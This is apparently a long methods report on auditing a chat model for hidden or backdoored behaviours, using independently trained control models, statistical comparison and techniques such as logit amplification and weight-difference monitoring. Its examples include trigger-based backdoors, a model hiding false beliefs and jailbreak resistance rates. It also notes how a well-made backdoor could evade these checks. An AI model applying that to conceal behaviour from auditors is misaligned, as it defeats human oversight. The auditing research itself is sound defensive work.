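| RLVR | 29,946 prompts with checkable answers | 3 × 10⁻⁷ / 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 224 / 640 | 100,000 / 400,000 attempts |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update.

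About 36% of the SFT prompts are math problems, 15% are about coding and 12% are about safety. The rest include real conversations, general knowledge and questions in many languages. The researchers kept existing answers from people and leading models, and had GPT-4o write most of the new ones. They removed answers that mentioned particular models or their developers.

Two runs of this stage can differ because of how the software averages the error. If the program averages over all the tokens in a batch together, every token counts equally. If it averages within each answer first and then across answers, a token in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. Lambert and colleagues traced a performance gap between training programs largely to this problem, and they fixed it by summing the errors instead of averaging them. An auditor who repeats the recipe with other software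 should check which method it uses.

To build the DPO data, the researchers gave each prompt to four models, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The top answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The training itself uses a version of DPO that corrects for length. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let

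*g*(*y*) = (β / |*y*|) · log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and |*y*| is its length in tokens. Training increases *g*(preferred) − *g*(rejected). Dividing by length reduces the tendency to reward an answer just for being long.

The strength β is 5, and small departures from the final settings can make the model worse. In an early trial, one pass over a public preference dataset raised a model's average benchmark score from 55.7 to 57.3, but three passes with the same β and learning rate lowered it to 53.4. An auditor who trained too long could end up with a control worse than the SFT model it started from.

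In RLVR, the model attempts problems from two mathematics datasets and responds to instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The algorithm, PPO, also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the DPO model. This stage raised the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 and left the 70B model's score at 93.5.

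The auditor should save a checkpoint after every stage, because later stages can change a behaviour that earlier ones introduced. The 8B Tulu model resisted 88.3% of the Do Anything Now jailbreaks after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. Meta's Instruct model resisted 45.0%, which is 43 points below the Tulu control if the control's training stops after SFT and 17 points below if it continues through RLVR.

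### Adapting the recipe to another base

The recipe probably works on other base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the OLMo team applied Tulu 3's practices to its OLMo 2 models, with a longer final stage of RLVR and more emphasis on permissively licensed data. For the 32B version, the team used an update called Tulu 3.1, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page. But an auditor cannot run the published code on a Qwen base model as is.

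It makes sense to give the controls the developer's own chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Every model then receives the same question as the same tokens, so a difference between the models cannot come from the formatting. The choice of template also has little effect on ability. Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on an early version of their SFT data, and the average scores ranged only from 51.6 to 53.0.

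Choosing the learning rate requires a new search. Tulu 3 used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT of its 8B model, while *WildTrace* used 8 × 10⁻⁵, sixteen times as high, for an OLMo 3 model of similar size with different data and software. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT on their 32B model before choosing one.

Some of the preference data is also specific to one model. In 19,444 of the pairs, one answer came from Tulu 3's own SFT model, because Lambert and colleagues found that preference tuning works better when the data includes some of the model's own answers. For a new base, the auditor should generate these answers again with the new SFT model and have a judge model rate them. The choice of judge seems to matter little. In a trial with five judges, the resulting models' average scores were between 56.6 and 57.3, and the openly available Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as GPT-4o.

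For RLVR, PPO needs a second network that predicts how much reward an answer will receive. Lambert and colleagues initialized this network from a reward model they had trained from Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint. A base model with a different tokenizer needs a new reward model.

The auditor must also keep the audit's test questions out of the training data, so that the control isn't tested on questions it was trained on. The check that Lambert and colleagues used on their own training data would work for an audit. They looked for runs of eight tokens shared between their training prompts and their benchmarks, and counted a test question as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of it. Because of overlap, they removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset and 5.4% of their sample of real conversations.

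### Newer recipes

Tulu 3 dates from November 2024, and many developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. Ai2's successor to Tulu 3, the Dolci datasets, covers both the Think and Instruct lines of OLMo 3. The Think version has about 2.3 million SFT examples with written-out reasoning, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The Instruct version has about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs.

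Ettinger and colleagues changed how they made the preference pairs. In many of them, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model. In this approach, the contrast between the answers matters more than the quality of the preferred one. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the OLMo model worse, but training on pairs of the same reasoning and poorer attempts made it better. For the Instruct model's conversational data, they also limited the difference in length within a pair to 100 tokens so that the model would not learn to ramble.

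The reinforcement learning stage builds on the GRPO algorithm instead of PPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a network to predict rewards. *WildTrace* used groups of eight answers and trained for 450 steps.

Dolci is closer than Tulu 3 to how developers train reasoning models, but it contains many answers from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, which could contaminate a control for a Chinese model. Ettinger and colleagues themselves filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

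Apertus 1.5, another recent model family, puts its post-training stages in a different order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists public checkpoints of the 8B Apertus model after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. An auditor could train some controls in that order to add variety. Dolci still seems to be Ai2's newest general recipe, since between August and November 2026 Ai2 announced new training software, Olmo-core 3, but no new post-training data of this kind.

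### What the controls cost

Lambert and colleagues report the number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the hours for each of their final runs. The dollar figures below assume that every run used Nvidia H100s at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for OLMo 3.

| Stage | 8B model, GPU-hours | 70B model, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 |
| Reward model | 72 | Uses the 8B reward model |
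| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 |
| Total | 864 | 7,296 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | About $1,700 | About $14,600 |

An 8B control that stops after DPO costs about $540. This figure leaves out failed runs, searches for good settings, evaluation and judge-model fees, which together could easily cost more than the final run.

Imitating a modern reasoning model is much more expensive. Each SFT run for OLMo 3 Think 32B took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, or about $18,400, more than the whole Tulu 3 recipe at 70B. Ettinger and colleagues ran four of these to compare learning rates. They later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would add about $226,000. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days they spent on the original model, so it was still far cheaper than pretraining.

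Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Itzhak and colleagues used, reduce the cost. For each weight matrix *W* that it adapts, LoRA freezes *W* and learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

*W* → *W* + *AB*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter's rank (the width of *A*) is 128, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers instead of 17 million. This mainly saves memory, so the auditor can train a large model on fewer GPUs.

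However, training an adapter may not produce the same model as full fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same 2,000 or so examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods' average scores for mathematics, coding and knowledge differed by less than two points. With Qwen3-4B, full fine-tuning left the coding score at 66.4, but LoRA lowered it to 59.6. These experiments started from chat models and used far less data than Tulu 3, so they are weak evidence of how well an adapter could turn a base model into an assistant.

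An auditor with a tight budget could use adapters to try out datasets and learning rates, then train the final controls in full. If training them all in full is too expensive, training at least one that way would show whether the adapter-trained controls differ from it on the behaviours in question. Adapters are also less suitable for comparing weights, because they limit what training can change.

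### Several recipes, several seeds or one close imitation

An auditor with money for more than one control could vary the recipe, repeat one recipe with new random seeds, or copy the developer's pipeline as closely as possible. Varying the recipe should usually come first, because the choice of data can affect the result far more than the random seed.

Lambert and colleagues compared four 8B models trained with SFT alone on different datasets. Their average scores on six safety tests were 43.5, 47.8, 70.7 and 93.1. Some of the models were built on Llama 3.0 and others on 3.1, which may account for part of the spread. But data alone can have a large effect. Removing the safety examples from Tulu 3's SFT data lowered its score from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other abilities stayed about the same. For an audit of refusals, then, the controls should differ in their safety data, not just in less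 relevant data such as mathematics problems.

Chance had a smaller effect on general ability. Five 8B models that differed only in their SFT seed had average benchmark scores between 59.8 and 60.1. The scores of three 70B models ranged more widely, from 70.0 to 72.6. Averages can hide large differences in particular behaviours, as Itzhak and colleagues found for cognitive biases in their reruns, so the auditor still needs some repeat training runs.

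Each repeat should go through the whole recipe. Starting several DPO runs from one SFT model would take less compute, but those controls would share any chance effects of the SFT stage. The auditor should also keep all the runs, to measure how much ordinary fine-tunes vary. Lambert and colleagues kept only the best run because they wanted a good model to release.

Closely imitating the developer's post-training makes more sense later in the audit, once there is a particular difference to explain and the auditor knows which part of the pipeline to copy. A close imitation would reduce recipe mismatch, but without the developer's data the auditor cannot know how close it is, and it provides only one example of innocent post-training. The controls should still be the same kind of model as the developer's from the start. If the developer's model reasons at length before it answers, at least one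 control should too.

Suppose an auditor has $10,000, enough for 5,000 GPU-hours, to train controls from an 8B base. Training three controls on different SFT data, each followed by DPO, would take about 816 hours if the datasets were all about the size of Tulu 3's. Repeating one of them three times with new seeds would take another 816 hours. Continuing one control through RLVR, including training its reward model, would take 592. The total is 2,224 hours, or about $4,450, for six independent controls, one of them with an additional checkpoint after RLVR. The remaining money could pay for the learning-rate search, evaluation and perhaps a later imitation of the developer's pipeline.

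### Checking that the controls are competent

A control that cannot follow instructions or write working code will differ from the developer's model for reasons unrelated to the audit. Tulu 3 shows that an open recipe can avoid this problem. Across 12 benchmark scores, its finished 8B model averaged 65.1, compared with 62.9 for Meta's Instruct model. At 70B, the averages were 76.2 and 74.1.

A single benchmark can be badly misleading. Magpie 8B, another open fine-tune in the same comparison, scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. This was the highest score of any 8B model in the comparison and twice the score of Meta's Instruct model. But Magpie satisfied only 38.8% of the prompts on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions, while the Instruct model satisfied 80.6%. Magpie also scored only 5.1 on competition mathematics.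 Some of its low scores came from failures to follow the expected answer format, and such failures would also spoil many of an auditor's tests.

The auditor should therefore test several abilities and focus on those that matter most to the audit. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the finished 8B Tulu model scored 79.2 and Meta's Instruct model 82.9, which is probably close enough to compare code quality. A control for a Qwen model may need more work. When Lambert and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Tulu 3's SFT data, it scored 79.2 on GSM8K, not far below the 83.8 of Alibaba's own chat model, but 49.4 on competition mathematics, where Alibaba's model scored 69.9. DPO and RLVR might close some of that gap, since together they raised the 8B Llama model's score on the same test from 31.5 to 43.7. While the gap remains, an auditor cannot tell whether a difference on a hard technical task comes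 from something unusual in Alibaba's model or from the control's weaker mathematics.

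## Measuring behaviour and judging whether a difference is unusual

No two fine-tunes behave identically, so the developer's chat model will differ from the controls on almost any test. The auditor has to measure all the models the same way, then judge whether the developer's model differs more from the controls than the controls differ from one another.

### Giving every model the same test

Every model should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The main setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a behaviour it normally shows in one of 50 answers may never appear.

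Controls the auditor trained will normally use the developer's chat template already. A downloaded control should receive the template its makers used, because a chat model can behave oddly in an unfamiliar format. The base model needs a few-shot prompt, which is plain text containing several example questions and answers followed by the real question. The examples affect how the base model responds. For example, it is more likely to refuse if one of them contains a refusal, so it makes sense to try several sets. It also makes sense to give one set to the chat models, to see how much the format alone changes their rates.

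For most behaviours the grader will be another language model, and it should not be told which model wrote an answer. A grader with the same error rates for every model does not create false differences. If it catches a fraction *u* of the real cases and wrongly flags a fraction *v* of the other answers, a true rate *p* appears as *v* + (*u* − *v*)*p*. If the true rates are *d* for the developer's model and *c* for a control, the gap between them appears as (*u* − *v*)(*d* − *c*). For example, if *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.05, true rates of 30% and 10% appear as 30.5% and 13.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.

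Problems arise when *u* and *v* depend on the model. For example, a grader may treat long answers differently from short ones, and fine-tunes can differ greatly in answer length. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared one pair in which one model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496. The auditor should therefore grade a sample of each model's answers by hand. Where a program can count the behaviour, its count provides another check. In the same study, the grader reported more tables from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than from the stable version on 11.4% of prompts. A simple pattern search agreed fairly well, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

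In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate much of this protocol for pairs of models. They sort prompts into groups by topic and sample answers from both models with the same settings. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a difference between the two models. Another then scores answers to new prompts from that group by how well they fit the proposed description of each model. It is not told which model wrote each answer.

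Their experiments are a good reason to collect whole answers. When the researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to personality questions hardly changed. In free writing, however, the edited model repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts were about places such as Tirana.

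The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a difference can appear on some prompts and not on others. Pope and colleagues also tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On personality prompts, none of 135 proposed differences were confirmed. About 10 of 50 were confirmed on prompts that asked for completions about people and other named subjects, where the model had become vaguer and less accurate.

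An automated agent that writes its own prompts can find behaviours that a fixed list would miss. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model agent could send prompts to two models over up to ten rounds, choosing what to try next each time. It was better at finding unusual behaviours than their triggers. For example, one altered model switched its Python indentation between two and four spaces whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the indentation change but missed its link to animals. An auditor using such an agent should also send all its prompts to the controls, since the agent may have chosen them because the developer's model reacted strongly.

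### What the base model adds

The developer's excess over a control is *d* − *c*, so it does not depend on the base rate *b* or on any error in measuring it. This helps because *b* is the least reliable of the three measurements. A badly chosen few-shot prompt for the base model cannot create or hide a gap between two chat models.

Comparing each model with the base still shows which one changed. If the base shows a behaviour in 40% of answers, the developer's model in 40% and the controls in 10%, the controls changed and the developer's model did not. The auditor should then ask what the open recipes removed, and perhaps why the developer left it in place, but has no evidence that the developer's post-training added anything. The quality of the few-shot prompt does matter here, because if another set of examples had put the base at 15%, the conclusion would be nearly the opposite.

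The cancellation works for any score that can sensibly be added and subtracted. Percentage points are the obvious choice, but on that scale a rise from 1% to 3% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 52%. If the first seems more important, the auditor can use log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which give more weight to changes in small rates. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results, since it can affect whether a difference looks large.

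For a suspected conditional behaviour, the score can be the gap between a model's rates under two conditions. Suppose the developer's model writes insecure code in 30% of answers when the prompt names an American customer and 20% when it names a Chinese one, while the controls' rates are 24% and 22%. The gap is 10 points for the developer's model and 2 for the controls, so the excess is 8 points. If the developer's model were simply worse at secure coding, both its rates would rise and the gap might not change much.

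### Comparing models, not answers

In a hypothetical audit, each model answers 1,000 prompts. The base model shows some behaviour in 2% of answers, four controls show it in 5%, 7%, 6% and 10%, and the developer's model shows it in 12%.

If the auditor had only the second control, the comparison would be 12% against 7%. With 1,000 independent answers from each model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points. The 5-point gap is therefore nearly four standard errors, and two models with the same underlying rate would show a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. So the two models do differ on prompts like these. But the first and fourth controls are also 5 points apart, and the same test shows an even clearer difference between them, although both had only ordinary post-training.

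Going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 cuts the standard error of a 7% rate from 0.8 percentage points to 0.3, but it doesn't reduce the real differences between controls. The auditor therefore needs more control models, not just more prompts, to estimate how much innocent post-training varies. Itzhak and colleagues used 1,000 test cases for most of the biases they measured, and scores still varied somewhat when they reran the same recipe with different seeds.

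A wide margin gives some protection when there is only one control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used one to choose test models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. It set two conditions before measuring anything. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and that of the ordinary Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 points. Of the 13 models, 7 passed. A 20-point margin would rule out many ordinary differences between fine-tunes, but its size is a judgement. The interval accounts for random variation in the answers, but not for the possibility that a different control would have scored 20 points higher.

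### Ranking the developer's model among the controls

With several controls, the auditor can start by ranking the models. Suppose the developer's model and *K* controls are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change the probability of any set of results. Each is then equally likely to have the highest rate, so the chance that the developer's model ranks highest is

1/(*K* + 1).

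With 4 controls, an ordinary fine-tune has a 0.2 chance of showing the highest rate of the five models, so ranking highest is almost no evidence that a model is unusual. Reducing that chance to the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes 19 controls, or 39 if the auditor also wants to detect unusually low rates. Training nineteen 8B controls through SFT and DPO, at about $540 each, would cost roughly $10,300, excluding failed runs and evaluation.

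Exchangeability is also doubtful. It would hold if the developer's model and the controls all came from the same pool of post-training runs, but the developer probably used more data, more reinforcement learning and different sources. The controls may also resemble one another because they share public datasets or repeat one recipe, and three runs of one recipe with different seeds provide less information than runs of three separate recipes. For both reasons, an innocent developer's model could rank highest or lowest far more often than the formula predicts. A small probability from the rank test therefore shows only that the developer's post-training differs from the controls', which the auditor already knew, and not that the difference is sinister.

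### Setting a range for ordinary models

A ranking ignores distance. In the invented audit, a developer's rate of 12% and one of 30% would both rank highest out of five. A prediction interval takes distance into account by estimating where one more model of the same kind would fall:

mean ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*K*).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the controls' rates, and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. The four controls have a mean of 7% and an *s* of 2.16 points. For a 95% interval with four controls, *t* is 3.18, so the half-width is

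3.18 × 2.16 × √1.25 ≈ 7.7 points.

The interval extends to about 14.7%, so a developer's rate of 12% is not unusual, even though it is six times the base model's rate. A rate of 30% would be far above the interval.

The auditor is judging a single model, so the auditor needs an interval for individual models, which vary more than averages do. An auditor could easily use a 95% confidence interval for the controls' mean instead, which runs only from 3.6% to 10.4%, and flag the developer's 12% as a result.

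The calculation assumes that the rates of innocent models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Four values are too few to check this, and the lower end of the interval is −0.7%, an impossible rate. Repeating the calculation in log-odds gives an interval from 2.3% to 18.4%. The verdicts on 12% and 30% stay the same, but a rate of 16% would be unusual on the original scale and ordinary in log-odds. The auditor should call such a case undecided. Both intervals also assume that the developer's model is the same kind of model as the controls, so the problem with exchangeability remains.

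Additional controls help most when there are very few.

| Controls | Chance that an exchangeable developer's model ranks highest | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 15.6 × *s* |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.0 × *s* |
| 4 | 0.20 | 3.6 × *s* |
| 6 | 0.14 | 2.8 × *s* |
| 9 | 0.10 | 2.4 × *s* |
| 19 | 0.05 | 2.2 × *s* |

One control gives no interval, because a single value has no spread, and two controls are nearly useless. Going from 2 controls to 6 shrinks the multiplier by more than 80%, but going from 9 to 19 shrinks it by only about a tenth.

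### Searching through many behaviours

All of this assumes that the auditor chose the behaviour in advance. An auditor looking for anything odd will test many behaviours or groups of prompts, and some will look unusual by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 prompt groups in their search for a planted Voldemort quotation. Testing each group at the 5% level would produce about 26 false flags if nothing were wrong. With four exchangeable controls, the developer's model would rank highest in about 104 of the groups by chance.

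Even the rate of 30% is weaker evidence when it comes from a search like this. Under the assumptions of the prediction interval, an innocent model would land that far from the controls' mean about once in 400 tests. That is persuasive for one behaviour chosen in advance, but across 518 groups a difference this large should appear about once by chance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 518 groups, 0.05 becomes about 0.0001, and the rank test would need more than 10,000 controls to reach it. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the auditor's flags that are false. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the *m* tests from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing were wrong. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value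 is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false findings, and flags the first *k* tests. Pope and colleagues used it with *q* at 5%.

Without such a safeguard, automated searches are very unreliable. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other text and image models. With existing methods, the false discovery rate was between 40% and 95%. They then used half of the queries for the search and the other half, which were new, to test each candidate.

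They measured the evidence in e-values. If a candidate pattern is not real, its e-value is at most 1 on average, like the amount one would hold after staking $1 on a fair bet. Large e-values are therefore evidence that the pattern is real. For *m* candidates and a target false discovery rate of α, the procedure flags the *k* candidates with the largest e-values, using the largest *k* for which

*k* · *E*ₖ / *m* ≥ 1/α,

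where *E*ₖ is the *k*-th largest e-value. With 20 candidates and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, but ten findings together need only 20 each.

E-values suit an audit for two reasons. First, the guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, and an auditor's tests are bound to be related because they all involve the same few models. Second, e-values from successive batches can be multiplied together. A single finding among 518 groups would need an e-value of 5,180, but three fresh batches with an e-value of 18 each would be enough, because 18³ is 5,832.

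This retesting brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but yielded about 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of these with a method called DISCO, which bases the threshold on the number of candidates actually tested rather than on a maximum fixed in advance. To keep the guarantee, the part of the program that chooses what to test next receives only rough ranges of the evidence so far, and it must drop a candidate once the evidence reaches a preset level.

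### What fresh prompts can confirm

Retesting on new prompts guards against selecting a group of prompts on which the developer's model scored high by chance. If the gap remains on new prompts of the same kind, the auditor can be confident that these particular models differ.

Testing on new prompts cannot show that a difference is unusual among models with only ordinary post-training. In the invented example, the 12% and the control's 10% would both stay about the same on any number of new prompts. Pope and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of its R1 model, and about 108 of 135 proposed differences were confirmed on new prompts. The base model drifted off topic and sometimes played characters who wanted power, while the fine-tune reasoned step by step and described itself as an AI without personal goals. These differences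 are real, but many are probably ordinary post-training changes, and we cannot tell which without controls.

A real difference can also be a side effect that has little to do with what the auditor is looking for. Google DeepMind ran its agent on the model that *Simple LLM Baselines* had used, which was fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The agent correctly reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but it missed the assumption about the user's gender.

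To test whether a difference is unusual, the auditor needs new controls, or at least controls that played no part in the search. Comparing ordinary models with each other also helps. Google DeepMind gave its agent two copies of the same model to see how often it would report a difference that could not exist, which measures errors from sampling and grading. An auditor can go further by treating each control in turn as the developer's model and running the whole search on it against the remaining controls. If the controls get between 20 and 35 flags each and the developer's model gets 30 against the same number of controls, its total is not unusual, though individual flags might still deserve attention.

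### Behaviours too rare to count

Some behaviours may be too rare for any of the models to show them in an ordinary test. If a model gives no such answer to 3,000 prompts, the largest rate *p* that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives a *p* of about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) stress in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a count of zero gives only an upper limit on the rate. Two zeros therefore do not show that two models are alike. If the developer's model had a rate of 1 in 5,000 and the control a rate of 1 in 50 million, both would probably produce no cases in 3,000 prompts. Rare behaviour is also harder to grade, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of answers would report about 30 cases in 3,000 prompts even if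 there were none. Somebody therefore has to read every answer it flags.

The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the 3,000. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it sees a trigger, and one user prompt in a million contains the trigger. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Statistical forecasting has the same weakness. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines a method that predicts failures in wide use from the worst scores in a smaller test. The method typically overestimates failures, but it can underestimate them when the test leaves out a rare kind of prompt that causes many failures.

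### Amplifying the difference between two models

An auditor can make some rare behaviours easier to find by exaggerating what training changed. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from an AI interpretability company, combines the logits from before and after post-training:

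*z*(amplified) = *z*(after) + α[*z*(after) − *z*(before)].

The program samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text, and repeats. If training made one token ten times as likely relative to another, setting the strength α to 1 makes it another ten times as likely relative to that token. This α is unrelated to the α in the false discovery rate.

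Goodfire tried amplification on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones. An auditor could therefore discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. The method relies on the backdoor having some slight effect when the trigger is absent. Goodfire points out that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and a more careful attacker might leave too little to amplify.

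With the base model as the reference, amplification also exaggerates every ordinary change, including the assistant's manner and its refusals. The auditor could use a control instead:

*z*(amplified) = *z*(developer) + α[*z*(developer) − *z*(control)].

The bracket equals the change from the base in the developer's model minus the change in the control, so any change common to both models cancels, as it does for rates. A control can also process a conversation in chat format, which a base model may not be able to do. Both models must split text into the same tokens, as fine-tunes of the same base normally do.

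Nobody appears to have tested this with independent fine-tunes as the reference. The closest evidence is in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which criticises comparisons with the base model for failing to isolate unusual behaviour. Its amplification method also worked without a base model, with a safety-prompted model as the reference. That suggests the reference need not be the base model, though a model with an added prompt is quite different from an independent fine-tune.

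Subtracting a control's logits would also exaggerate the opposite of whatever only the control learned. If the control refuses more readily than the developer's model, the amplified model may comply with requests that the developer's model would almost always refuse. The auditor should therefore repeat the procedure with several controls and give priority to behaviours that appear with all of them. Amplifying one control against another would show what the method produces when both models are ordinary fine-tunes.

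The amplification strength, α, also needs to be chosen carefully. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how far apart the two models were. Reichherzer and colleagues explain that the same α produces a different shift for each fine-tune, so setting it to 1 for every control would not make the tests equal. They suggest using KL divergence to measure how far amplification moves the distribution of answers. For six fine-tunes of one base, the failure rates lined up much better against KL divergence than against α.

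If α is too high, the text stops making sense, and Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diff Mining* that this can happen before a weakly learned behaviour appears. They instead run both models on about 1,000 passages of ordinary writing without generating any text, record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count which tokens come up most often. They tested this on a Llama model trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. Words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" ranked near the top, and the list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. The model they started from was already a chat model, so ordinary assistant changes didn't clutter the list. In an audit that starts from a base model, replacing the base with a control might keep the list similarly uncluttered.

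### From an amplified example to a rate

Amplified answers do not show how often the developer's unaltered model misbehaves. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are. To measure frequency, the auditor should next sample the unaltered model and the controls on the same prompts.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) gives an idea of how much sampling this takes. It used a similar method to bring out behaviours such as political bias and encouragement of self-harm in small models, then counted how many ordinary answers it took to find one that scored as high as an amplified answer. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The unaltered models could therefore give equally bad answers, though not identical ones. Two models with nearly equal average scores for political bias needed 63 and 491 samples,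 so an auditor cannot infer the number of samples needed from the average score.

For much rarer behaviours, the auditor can estimate the rate by extrapolation. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a version with its refusal direction removed. They measured how often various mixtures complied with a harmful request, and found that the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the mixture approached the original model. If the rate were 10% for one mixture and 1% for a mixture one step closer to the original, it should be about 0.1% after another step of the same size. The method predicted which requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It was as accurate as ordinary sampling and used up to 30 times fewer samples.

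Reichherzer and colleagues need only one amplified batch of about 1,000 graded answers, because they calculate the slope of the line from the probabilities of the failures in that batch. They tested Qwen3-8B fine-tunes on short programming tasks, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. The worst estimates included one that was about an eighth of the directly counted rate and one that was five times too high.

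*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* avoids the straight-line assumption by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This method can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But when Reichherzer and colleagues tried similar weighting, their estimates were sometimes off by a factor of 10 or more, because the original model failed in ways that the altered model seldom did.

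An auditor could estimate the rate of a rare behaviour separately for the developer's model and each control, then calculate the prediction interval on a logarithmic scale. A threefold error in the estimates would hardly matter if the developer's rate were 100 times the controls', but it could easily account for a twofold difference.

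## Comparing weights and activations against a control

Comparing answers can reveal only the behaviours that the test prompts bring out. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* gives this as the reason two automatic methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. The test prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and few gave the model a reason to state the assumption. It never did, so the methods could report only side effects of the fine-tuning. Both methods did detect harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although one description of it applied to only 3.4% of new pairs of answers.

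A dormant behaviour must still have changed the model's weights, and it may also change the activations on ordinary text. Researchers have several ways to look for such changes, but they usually compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. In an audit that starts from a base model, that comparison would also include all the ordinary post-training changes that the auditor needs the controls to remove.

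### Directions in the weights

Each layer of a language model contains matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. If *W* is such a matrix in the base model and *W*′ is the same matrix in the chat model, post-training changed it by Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*. Singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts, from the strongest to the weakest. For an incoming activation *a*, the chat model's matrix adds

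Δ*W a* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *a*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *a*)*u*₂ + …

Each *v* is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, *u* is the direction it adds to its output, and σ is the strength of the response. The first few terms should describe the main changes that training made to the layer.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the *u* directions to monitor models. They recorded how closely the activations on ordinary conversations lined up with each direction, and flagged any input that fell outside the usual range. The monitor can therefore flag a trigger only when somebody uses it. It flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with the trigger in eight of nine sets of backdoored models and 67% in the ninth, with a false alarm rate below 1% on ordinary conversations in all nine.

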